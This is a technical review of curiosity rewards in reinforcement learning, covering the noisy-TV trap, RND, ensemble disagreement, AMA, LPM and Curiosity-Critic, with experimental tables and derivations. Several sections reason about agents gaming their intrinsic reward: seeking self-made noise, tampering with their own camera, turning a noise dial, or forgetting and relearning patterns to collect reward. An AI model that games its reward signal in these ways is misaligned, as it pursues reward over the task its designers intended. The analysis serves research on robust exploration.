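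In *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) show an agent repeatedly shooting at a wall to mark it. They explain that the result of a shot should be predictable in theory but was too hard for the agent's model to predict, so the surprise did not necessarily involve chance. The wall was therefore an ordinary counterpart of the deterministic box that surprises a limited agent. Inverse-dynamics features should preserve the flash, as they do a picture that changes when the agent presses a button.

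Curiosity still helped somewhat when there was a goal to find, despite the firing. In a maze with doors, the curious agents averaged 2.7 points and the agents without curiosity averaged 1.5. Both scores are poor, since each visit to the goal earned 10 points and even the curious agents reached it only about once in four episodes.

Savinov and colleagues then removed the goal and measured how much of the maze the agents covered. They also trained agents without the firing action, which makes this the best-controlled case. The table gives average coverage scores over 30 runs, in units proportional to the number of grid cells visited.

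| Agent | Gadget available | Gadget removed |
|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 191 | 217 |
| Rewarded for prediction error (ICM) | 72 | 87 |
| Rewarded directly for covering ground | 796 | 795 |

The curious agents covered 38% as much ground as the agents without curiosity when both had the gadget, and 40% as much when neither did. Firing the gadget therefore cannot be the main reason they explored so little. Based on the videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that the agents stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a single step changed their view the most.

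That explanation is only a hypothesis, but it fits the design of the mazes. The simulator chose new textures at the start of every episode, so an agent could not learn them once and for all. Coverage with the gadget also rose early in training and then fell, whereas an agent that was merely slow to learn about walls should have explored more as its model improved. The agent had to fire shots to create novelty with the gadget, but the textures were already there and it only had to stand in the right place to see them.

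### Rallies that outlasted the emulator

Burda and colleagues' study of 54 environments included a version of the table-tennis game *Pong* in which a curiosity-driven system controlled both paddles. The two players shared the first layers of one network, and the system chose a pair of actions at each step, so it was closer to one agent playing both sides than to two rivals. Its reward was prediction error, and it received nothing for winning points.

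The rallies grew longer until the emulator, the program that runs the old game on a modern computer, reached a limit. It then cycled randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions.

The evidence does not support the idea that the agent had found a way to turn the game into a noisy television. The rallies were already growing before the emulator reached its limit, so the colours cannot explain that growth. The agent was also unlikely to plan for such a distant event. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting for these agents, a reward 1,000 steps away is weighted at less than a ten-thousandth of its full size. Burda and colleagues say that the colour change crashed the policy, and do not claim that the agent learned to seek it.

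The longer rallies are better evidence of self-produced surprise, because the agent's own strokes kept the ball moving. Burda and colleagues measured the length of whole games rather than single rallies. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so it contains 21 to 41 rallies. A closer contest could therefore at most roughly double a game's length, and any larger increase must come from longer rallies. As elsewhere in the study, the curve probably averages only three runs, and there is no comparison with an agent trained on a different reward.

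Whether this counts as a failure depends on what one wanted from the agent. A player trying to win would end a rally as soon as possible, but an agent that never misses has learned most of the skills of the game. Other agents in the same study show the same overlap between producing surprise and becoming competent:

- In a simulated juggling task with one paddle and two balls, the agent learned to intercept and strike the balls.
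- A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", developed a movement like walking.
- In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

None of these agents received a reward for the task. An agent that hits a ball because the result is hard to predict is producing its own surprise, just as the agent firing at the wall was, but the skill it learned was useful to people.

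### Lingering near danger

A second agent in Burda and colleagues' paper on random network distillation raises the same difficulty. One network with fixed random weights turns each observation into features, and another learns to reproduce them. The agent's curiosity reward is the error in reproducing these features, not the error in predicting what happens next. It is high for unfamiliar images and falls as the agent sees more images like them.

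Even without the game's points, this agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21. When it also received points, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects after collecting all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*. They don't report how often it happened or make a comparison that would isolate the cause, so the evidence is anecdotal.

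Their tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. A recording of one episode offers some support, since eight of the numbered spikes in the curiosity reward came as the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and four came as it lost a life.

The way Burda and colleagues added up rewards may also have given the agent less reason to avoid danger, though they do not connect the two. They stopped counting the game's points at "game over" but kept counting curiosity rewards into the next game, so that failing a difficult jump would not cut off the rewards for later discoveries. Once the agent had taken all the points within its reach, it would lose little by dying except the time needed to come back.

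Is this an agent addicted to its own excitement, or one that has not finished learning? Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction error can be high, and the distinction depends on which one applies:

1. The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
2. The outcome involves chance.
3. The predictor lacks necessary information or is too simple.
4. Training has failed to find the best predictor available.

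Designers want curiosity to reward only the first. Chance explains the movement between two rooms, and too simple a model probably explains the shots at the wall. Neither should apply to the agent near the skulls, because its target is a fixed function that the second network can in principle reproduce. If the first reason is correct, the agent lingers because it is still learning, and it should linger less as it sees more skulls from more positions.

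One could test this by training the agent for longer and checking whether the time it spends near the skull and the curiosity reward it receives there both decline. If the reward stayed high, that would suggest the fourth reason or an effect not on the list. Burda and colleagues report no such measurements, so the innocent reading is at least as plausible as the other.

### Did any of them alter their own sensors?

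The agents in these games could move a figure, a car or a paddle, and some could shoot or drop dynamite, but none of their actions changed how the image reached them. The agents near the textured walls came closest to manufacturing surprise, apparently choosing a position where their view changed more, but what they saw was really there. The colours in *Pong* disrupted the agent's view of the game, but as a side effect of playing for so long, not because the agent could control the display.

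The agents described earlier that could replace their view with photographs or random numbers had been given an action for that purpose. Those experiments show that a surprise-seeking agent may use such an action, but not that it would discover how to alter its sensor input using ordinary controls. None of the experiments without such an action shows a trained agent blurring or overwriting its own input for a curiosity reward, and the unmodified games gave it no means of doing so.

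If an agent could tamper with its own camera, covering the lens should interest it no more than pressing a button that makes its view constant. Blurring the image would usually make it easier to predict, but loosening a cable so that the picture flickers unpredictably would keep the agent's prediction error high. The effect of moving the camera rapidly is harder to judge because it depends on how well the agent's model can predict the new view from the movement, and a poor model might fail every time.

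A robot arm that can reach its own camera would be a suitable test if the experiment also included an otherwise identical arm without the curiosity reward. Arms that move at random will sometimes knock a camera, so only a difference between the two would show that curiosity was responsible. It is also unclear how often curious agents would meet simpler noise sources outside games. Mavor-Parker and colleagues called for research on this in the slides for their 2022 conference talk, and in their paper they suggest one possible example, a warehouse robot that stops to watch another robot whose goal it does not understand.

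## Which learned curiosity rewards withstand a noise source the agent controls?

Prediction error is high for noise as well as for anything new, so researchers have looked for rewards that fall to zero for noise but stay high for whatever an agent can still learn. They call uncertainty epistemic if more experience would remove it and aleatoric if it wouldn't. Some of these rewards have kept agents exploring even when an action could trigger noise, but the experiments used one fixed kind of noise at a time. An agent that could change the noise, or replace it with something learnable, might still collect reward without exploring.

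### Disagreement between several models

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) replaces the single forward model with an ensemble, a group of models that all learn to predict the next observation. The reward is the variance of their predictions, so it does not depend on what the agent then observes:

$$r_t = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[f_i(x_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th model, $x_t$ is the current observation and $a_t$ is the action. In an unfamiliar room the models make different guesses, which converge as the models train. The same should happen with the four-picture screen. The squared error is still 0.75 at every press, but all the models end up predicting the average picture, so the reward is zero.

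If each model estimates the average picture from its own sample of $n$ presses, the variance between the models, and so the reward, should average $0.75/n$, or 0.0075 after 100 presses. But neural networks do not usually weight all their data equally. If each model instead moves a tenth of the way towards every new picture, and the models train on different pictures, the variance levels off at about 0.04, so the agent would keep receiving about 5% of the reward it would get from prediction error.

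Mavor-Parker and colleagues simulated a simple case in which the models predicted a single number. The models' disagreement eventually fell both where the numbers were random and where they followed a smooth curve. Images add a difficulty because the picture on the screen is also the input for the next prediction. If every press brings a photograph the models have never seen, they may disagree about what follows it, even if they agree about familiar inputs.

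Ensembles did well in some of Mavor-Parker and colleagues' tests and badly in others. In the small grid world with the noise action, ensemble agents still explored more than agents without curiosity. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, where the action showed random photographs, they did significantly worse than agents using the method the researchers proposed. In *Super Mario Bros.* they did worse still when random pixels replaced the photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that an ensemble stops estimating epistemic uncertainty well when the trap contains many new states.

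### Random network distillation

The agent that lingered near skulls in *Montezuma's Revenge* used random network distillation (RND). Its reward is

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{f}(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the fixed random network and $\hat{f}$ is the one that learns to reproduce its output. Burda and colleagues chose this task because it contains no chance. The agent does not have to predict which picture will appear, only the features of a picture that it has already received. With four channels, $\hat{f}$ soon learns all four pictures and the reward fades. If the screen shows a new picture at every press, each one is an unfamiliar input and can bring more reward.

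This gap is hard to close without losing the benefit of the method. If $\hat{f}$ copied $f$ perfectly for every possible image, neither new pictures nor new rooms would bring any reward. Burda and colleagues checked that ordinary training does not go this far. They trained $\hat{f}$ on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on unseen examples of that digit. Its error will probably also be larger on kinds of photographs it has rarely seen.

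RND protects against chance in ordinary transitions. With sticky actions, Burda and colleagues' RND agent averaged 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 400 for the agent that moved back and forth between two rooms. In *Private Eye*, the scores were 8,666 and 33. But these games do not provide an endless supply of new pictures.

Bhaskara and Wang tested RND in a 30 by 30 grid with a practically endless supply of noise. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows 200 new random pixels at every visit. An RND agent that received its coordinates as input spent 52.8% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable left half, compared with 1.3% for one that received the pixels. The noise does not affect the coordinates, so they protect the agent, but an agent with only a camera would lack that protection. These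 agents had no action that generated noise and could control it only by choosing where to walk. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested RND in a grid world with and without a noise action, and it explored well when the action was unavailable but poorly when it was available.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep prediction error as the reward but subtract an estimate of the noise. Their aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs) have a network with two sets of outputs, a predicted value $\hat{\mu}_j$ for each pixel $j$ and a predicted variance $\hat{\sigma}^2_j$ around it:

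$$r_t = \sum_j \Big[(x_{t+1,j} - \hat{\mu}_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat{\sigma}^2_j\Big]$$

The number $\eta$ sets how much of the variance the agent subtracts. To learn the variance, the network minimises a loss that, for each pixel, is

$$\frac{(x_{t+1,j} - \hat{\mu}_j)^2}{\hat{\sigma}^2_j} + \lambda \log \hat{\sigma}^2_j$$

A larger predicted variance lowers the first term and raises the second. If the average squared error on a pixel is $E$, the loss is lowest when $\hat{\sigma}^2_j = E/\lambda$. A fully trained agent therefore receives an average reward of

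$$\Big(1 - \frac{\eta}{\lambda}\Big)E$$

for each noisy pixel. Mavor-Parker and colleagues do not give this expression, but it follows from their definitions. With $\eta = \lambda = 1$, pressing the button for one of four pictures pays nothing. In the two video games they used $\eta = 2$, so each press would cost the agent 0.75 and noise would become something to avoid.

In a grid world, noise hardly affected how many states the aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs) visited. In video games with random photographs as noise, AMAs did better than ensembles, random network distillation (RND), inverse-dynamics features and plain prediction error, although RND and inverse-dynamics features did better without noise. When random pixels replaced the photographs in *Super Mario Bros.*, only AMAs did not fail badly.

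Success in the grid world depended on $\lambda$. The table shows how many new states the agents found with $\eta = 1$.

| $\lambda$ | Without noise action | With noise action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

Agents with $\lambda = 1$ were almost completely trapped, although in theory this setting should remove the reward for noise exactly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the network predicted too little variance in this environment because the observations contained so few active values. They compensated by lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1, and limited the reward to between 0 and 1 in case the predicted variance was now too large.

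A designer can make such adjustments after seeing the noise, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar noise source must use settings chosen beforehand. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that future agents might estimate $\lambda$ from experience. They also warn that variance estimates may be unreliable for observations unlike the training data. This is a serious limitation for a curious agent, because its reward is meant to lead it to such observations.

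### Improvement on new observations

The method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), does not estimate the noise separately. It compares the current forward model with its previous version. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error on the new observation. A second network $g$ learns to forecast what this number would have been for the previous version, and the reward is the difference:

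$$r_t = g(x_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

If the previous version would typically have had an error of 0.4 and the current one has an error of 0.2, the reward is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. An improvement from 0.02 to 0.01 gives the same reward. When the agent changes channels at random, the two versions soon do equally badly on average, so the average reward falls to zero.

Both versions get their scores from observations they have not yet trained on. Comparing errors before and after training on the same picture would be misleading, because a model that has just trained on a random picture will predict that picture slightly better even though it has learned nothing about the next one.

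Scoring only new observations also blocks the encrypted-string exploit. LPM never rescores an old string, so the agent gets no reward when a key explains it. This follows from the formula, but the experiments in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* did not test it.

The theorem in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* shows that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a constant and, under further conditions, that each is zero exactly when the other is. This is weaker than the paper's description of the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which suggests that more information always brings more reward. If the constant is 1, an observation with an information gain of 1 could earn a reward of 5 while one with a gain of 2 earned only 3.

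The theorem also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and its reward differs slightly from the program's. The old error in the theorem is an average over many possible models, weighted by how probable each was beforehand, while the program forecasts it from the recent errors of one model.

The experiments give more direct support. In one test, networks had to predict the second of two handwritten digits. If the first was a 0, the second was the same image, and if the first was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's took about 400 steps and differed between the two kinds until then, so an agent could have favoured the random pairs during that time.

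In the three-room maze, LPM agents visited an average of 1,340 of the 2,176 possible states when standing still brought up a random photograph, and 1,434 when one wall showed static. Without noise, they visited about 1,269, a figure inferred from the published averages. There is no obvious reason for noise to improve exploration, so differences of this size may be due to chance. LPM's lead over the next best method, averaged over the three conditions, was only 95 states.

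The table compares the rewards in the experiment with a car in a valley. It gives the share of the 100 cells that each agent reached, averaged over five runs. It includes EDT, another method from 2025, which rewards observations that are far in time from anything in the agent's memory of the current episode.

| Reward | Without noise control | With noise control |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% ± 9.1 | 67.0% ± 14.6 |
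| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% ± 2.0 | 61.0% ± 5.0 |
| EDT | 82.2% ± 13.6 | 53.5% ± 10.5 |
| RND | 45.5% ± 14.5 | 28.0% ± 10.1 |
| AMA | 33.0% ± 12.3 | 13.2% ± 4.6 |

LPM lost the least coverage, but with noise it led the ensemble by only 6 points. If the ranges are standard deviations, that lead is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. The ensemble also explored more than LPM when there was no noise. AMA did poorly here, although it succeeded in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own tests. It had the lowest coverage even without noise, so its settings may have been poorly suited to this task.

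LPM also performed well in Atari games where an idle action displayed random photographs. It scored highest in four of six comparisons, and the noise reduced its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*. These agents received game points as well as the curiosity reward, and the points also discouraged idling.

### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang argue that a curiosity reward should count the model's improvement on everything the agent has visited, not just on the latest observation. Their ideal reward for each training update is the total drop in the model's error over that history. Calculating it directly would require testing the model on every past observation after every step.

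The sum becomes much simpler over a complete run without discounting, because the intermediate errors on each observation cancel, as they do for learning progress on fixed data. Adding up all the observations gives

$$\sum_t \big[e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where $e_t(\theta_t)$ is the error on observation $t$ when the agent first receives it, and $e_t(\theta_{\text{end}})$ is the error of the final model on the same observation. The agent can therefore receive its current error minus the error that will remain after training. It does not know the remaining error, so a second network, the critic $\phi$, estimates it:

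$$r_t = e_t(\theta_t) - \phi(x_t, a_t)$$

The critic learns from the model's error on each observation just after the model has trained on it. For fixed noise, the critic's estimate should approach the error that no training can remove, and the reward should fall to nearly zero.

Bhaskara and Wang compared this reward with others in their half-noisy grid, using five runs of 35,000 steps. The table shows the model's final error on the learnable cells and the share of the last 5,000 steps the agent spent among them.

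| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| RND with coordinates | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None, random moves | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Improvement on the latest observation | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| RND with pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

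Curiosity-Critic did best among the rewards that do not require knowing the true noise level. It was also the fastest, reaching an error below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND with coordinates. Time in the learnable half does not fully explain the results, because the agent with a bonus for rarely visited cells spent more time there than the better RND agent and still finished with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the time it spent on noisy cells, but that cannot explain why it did worse than the RND agent.

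The reward for improvement on the latest observation did poorly because it compares the model's error on the same random pattern before and after training on it. If the model predicts 0.5 for a pixel that turns out to be 1, training might move the prediction to 0.55 and reduce the error from 0.5 to 0.45. The next pattern allows a similar improvement, so noise keeps producing reward. The critic learns from the same after-training errors, so by this argument Curiosity-Critic also gives a small average reward for noise, though a much steadier one.

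The noise in this grid was also unusually easy to subtract. The best prediction for a random black or white pixel is 0.5, which is wrong by exactly 0.5 whichever colour appears. The error over 200 pixels is always about 7.07, so the critic only has to learn that one number.

Noise with a varying error would be harder to subtract, because Bhaskara and Wang set negative rewards to zero. If a screen's error were 5 or 9 with equal probability, an accurate critic would estimate 7, leaving rewards of −2 and 2. These average zero, but replacing the −2 with zero would raise the average to 1 for as long as the agent kept watching.

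### Changing the noise once the agent has learned it

An agent that controls a noise source might be able to change the kind of noise as well as trigger more of it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested photographs and random pixels in separate runs, and neither *Beyond Noisy-TVs* nor Bhaskara and Wang let the agent change the noise distribution during a run. The following argument therefore relies on the formulas rather than on experiments.

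Suppose an agent controls a dial that switches a screen's average squared error between 1 and 9, but the agent's model cannot observe the dial. The agent uses AMA with $\eta = \lambda = 1$, and the predicted variance moves a tenth of the way towards the true value at each step. When the agent turns the noise up, its average rewards are 8, 7.2, 6.48 and so on, for a total of 80. When it turns the noise down, the rewards are −8, −7.2, −6.48 and so on, for a total of −80, so the agent gains nothing from repeating the cycle.

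Setting negative rewards to zero removes this protection, because the agent keeps the 80 and never receives the negative rewards that would cancel it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues did this in the grid world but not in the video games. The grid world's upper limit of 1 on rewards would also reduce the gain. Curiosity-Critic would have the same weakness with Bhaskara and Wang's settings.

LPM reverses the signs. The agent loses reward when noise suddenly increases, because the current error exceeds $g$'s forecast, and gains reward when noise decreases. These changes should roughly cancel over a full cycle, since *Beyond Noisy-TVs* does not set negative rewards to zero.

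If the model can observe the dial, all three methods can learn a separate noise level for each position. Switching between familiar positions then stops earning curiosity reward, and the agent would keep needing new settings to earn more.

Rewards based on ensemble disagreement should be less sensitive to a hidden dial that controls the noise. When the agent turns the dial, the models all keep making the old prediction, so their disagreement stays low even though they are wrong. The agent would earn more reward by looking for settings that produce unfamiliar images, which would also bring reward under random network distillation (RND).

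Researchers could test this by giving one agent a second button that changes the noise distribution, and comparing it with an agent whose noise distribution changes equally often by itself. If only the first agent stayed with the screen, its control over the changes would be the likely cause.

### Replacing noise with something learnable

A more accurate noise estimate would not help against a machine that shows a repeating pattern until the agent has learned it and then switches to another. The patterns contain no noise to subtract, so even the agent that knew the true noise level in Bhaskara and Wang's grid would receive its full prediction error as reward for each new pattern. An ensemble's predictions would differ until its models had learned the pattern, and RND would reward any unfamiliar images in it.

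LPM offers some protection if the agent cannot tell that the pattern has changed. The sudden rise in error then lowers the agent's reward by about as much as learning the new pattern later raises it. But if each new pattern looks different from the old ones, $g$ can learn to predict high initial errors for unfamiliar patterns. Changing the pattern then no longer lowers the reward, and the agent is still rewarded each time it learns a new one.

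Curiosity-Critic's ideal reward has the same weakness as compression progress on a growing history, because relearning something after a second visit reduces the error on both visits. Bhaskara and Wang criticise older rewards for not discouraging damage to earlier learning, but over a full run their own objective can reward an agent for forgetting something and returning to relearn it.

None of these studies offered an agent a pattern machine or a way to erase what it had learned. A fair test of the pattern machine would place it beside an unexplored area with just as much to learn and measure how long the agent spent at each.
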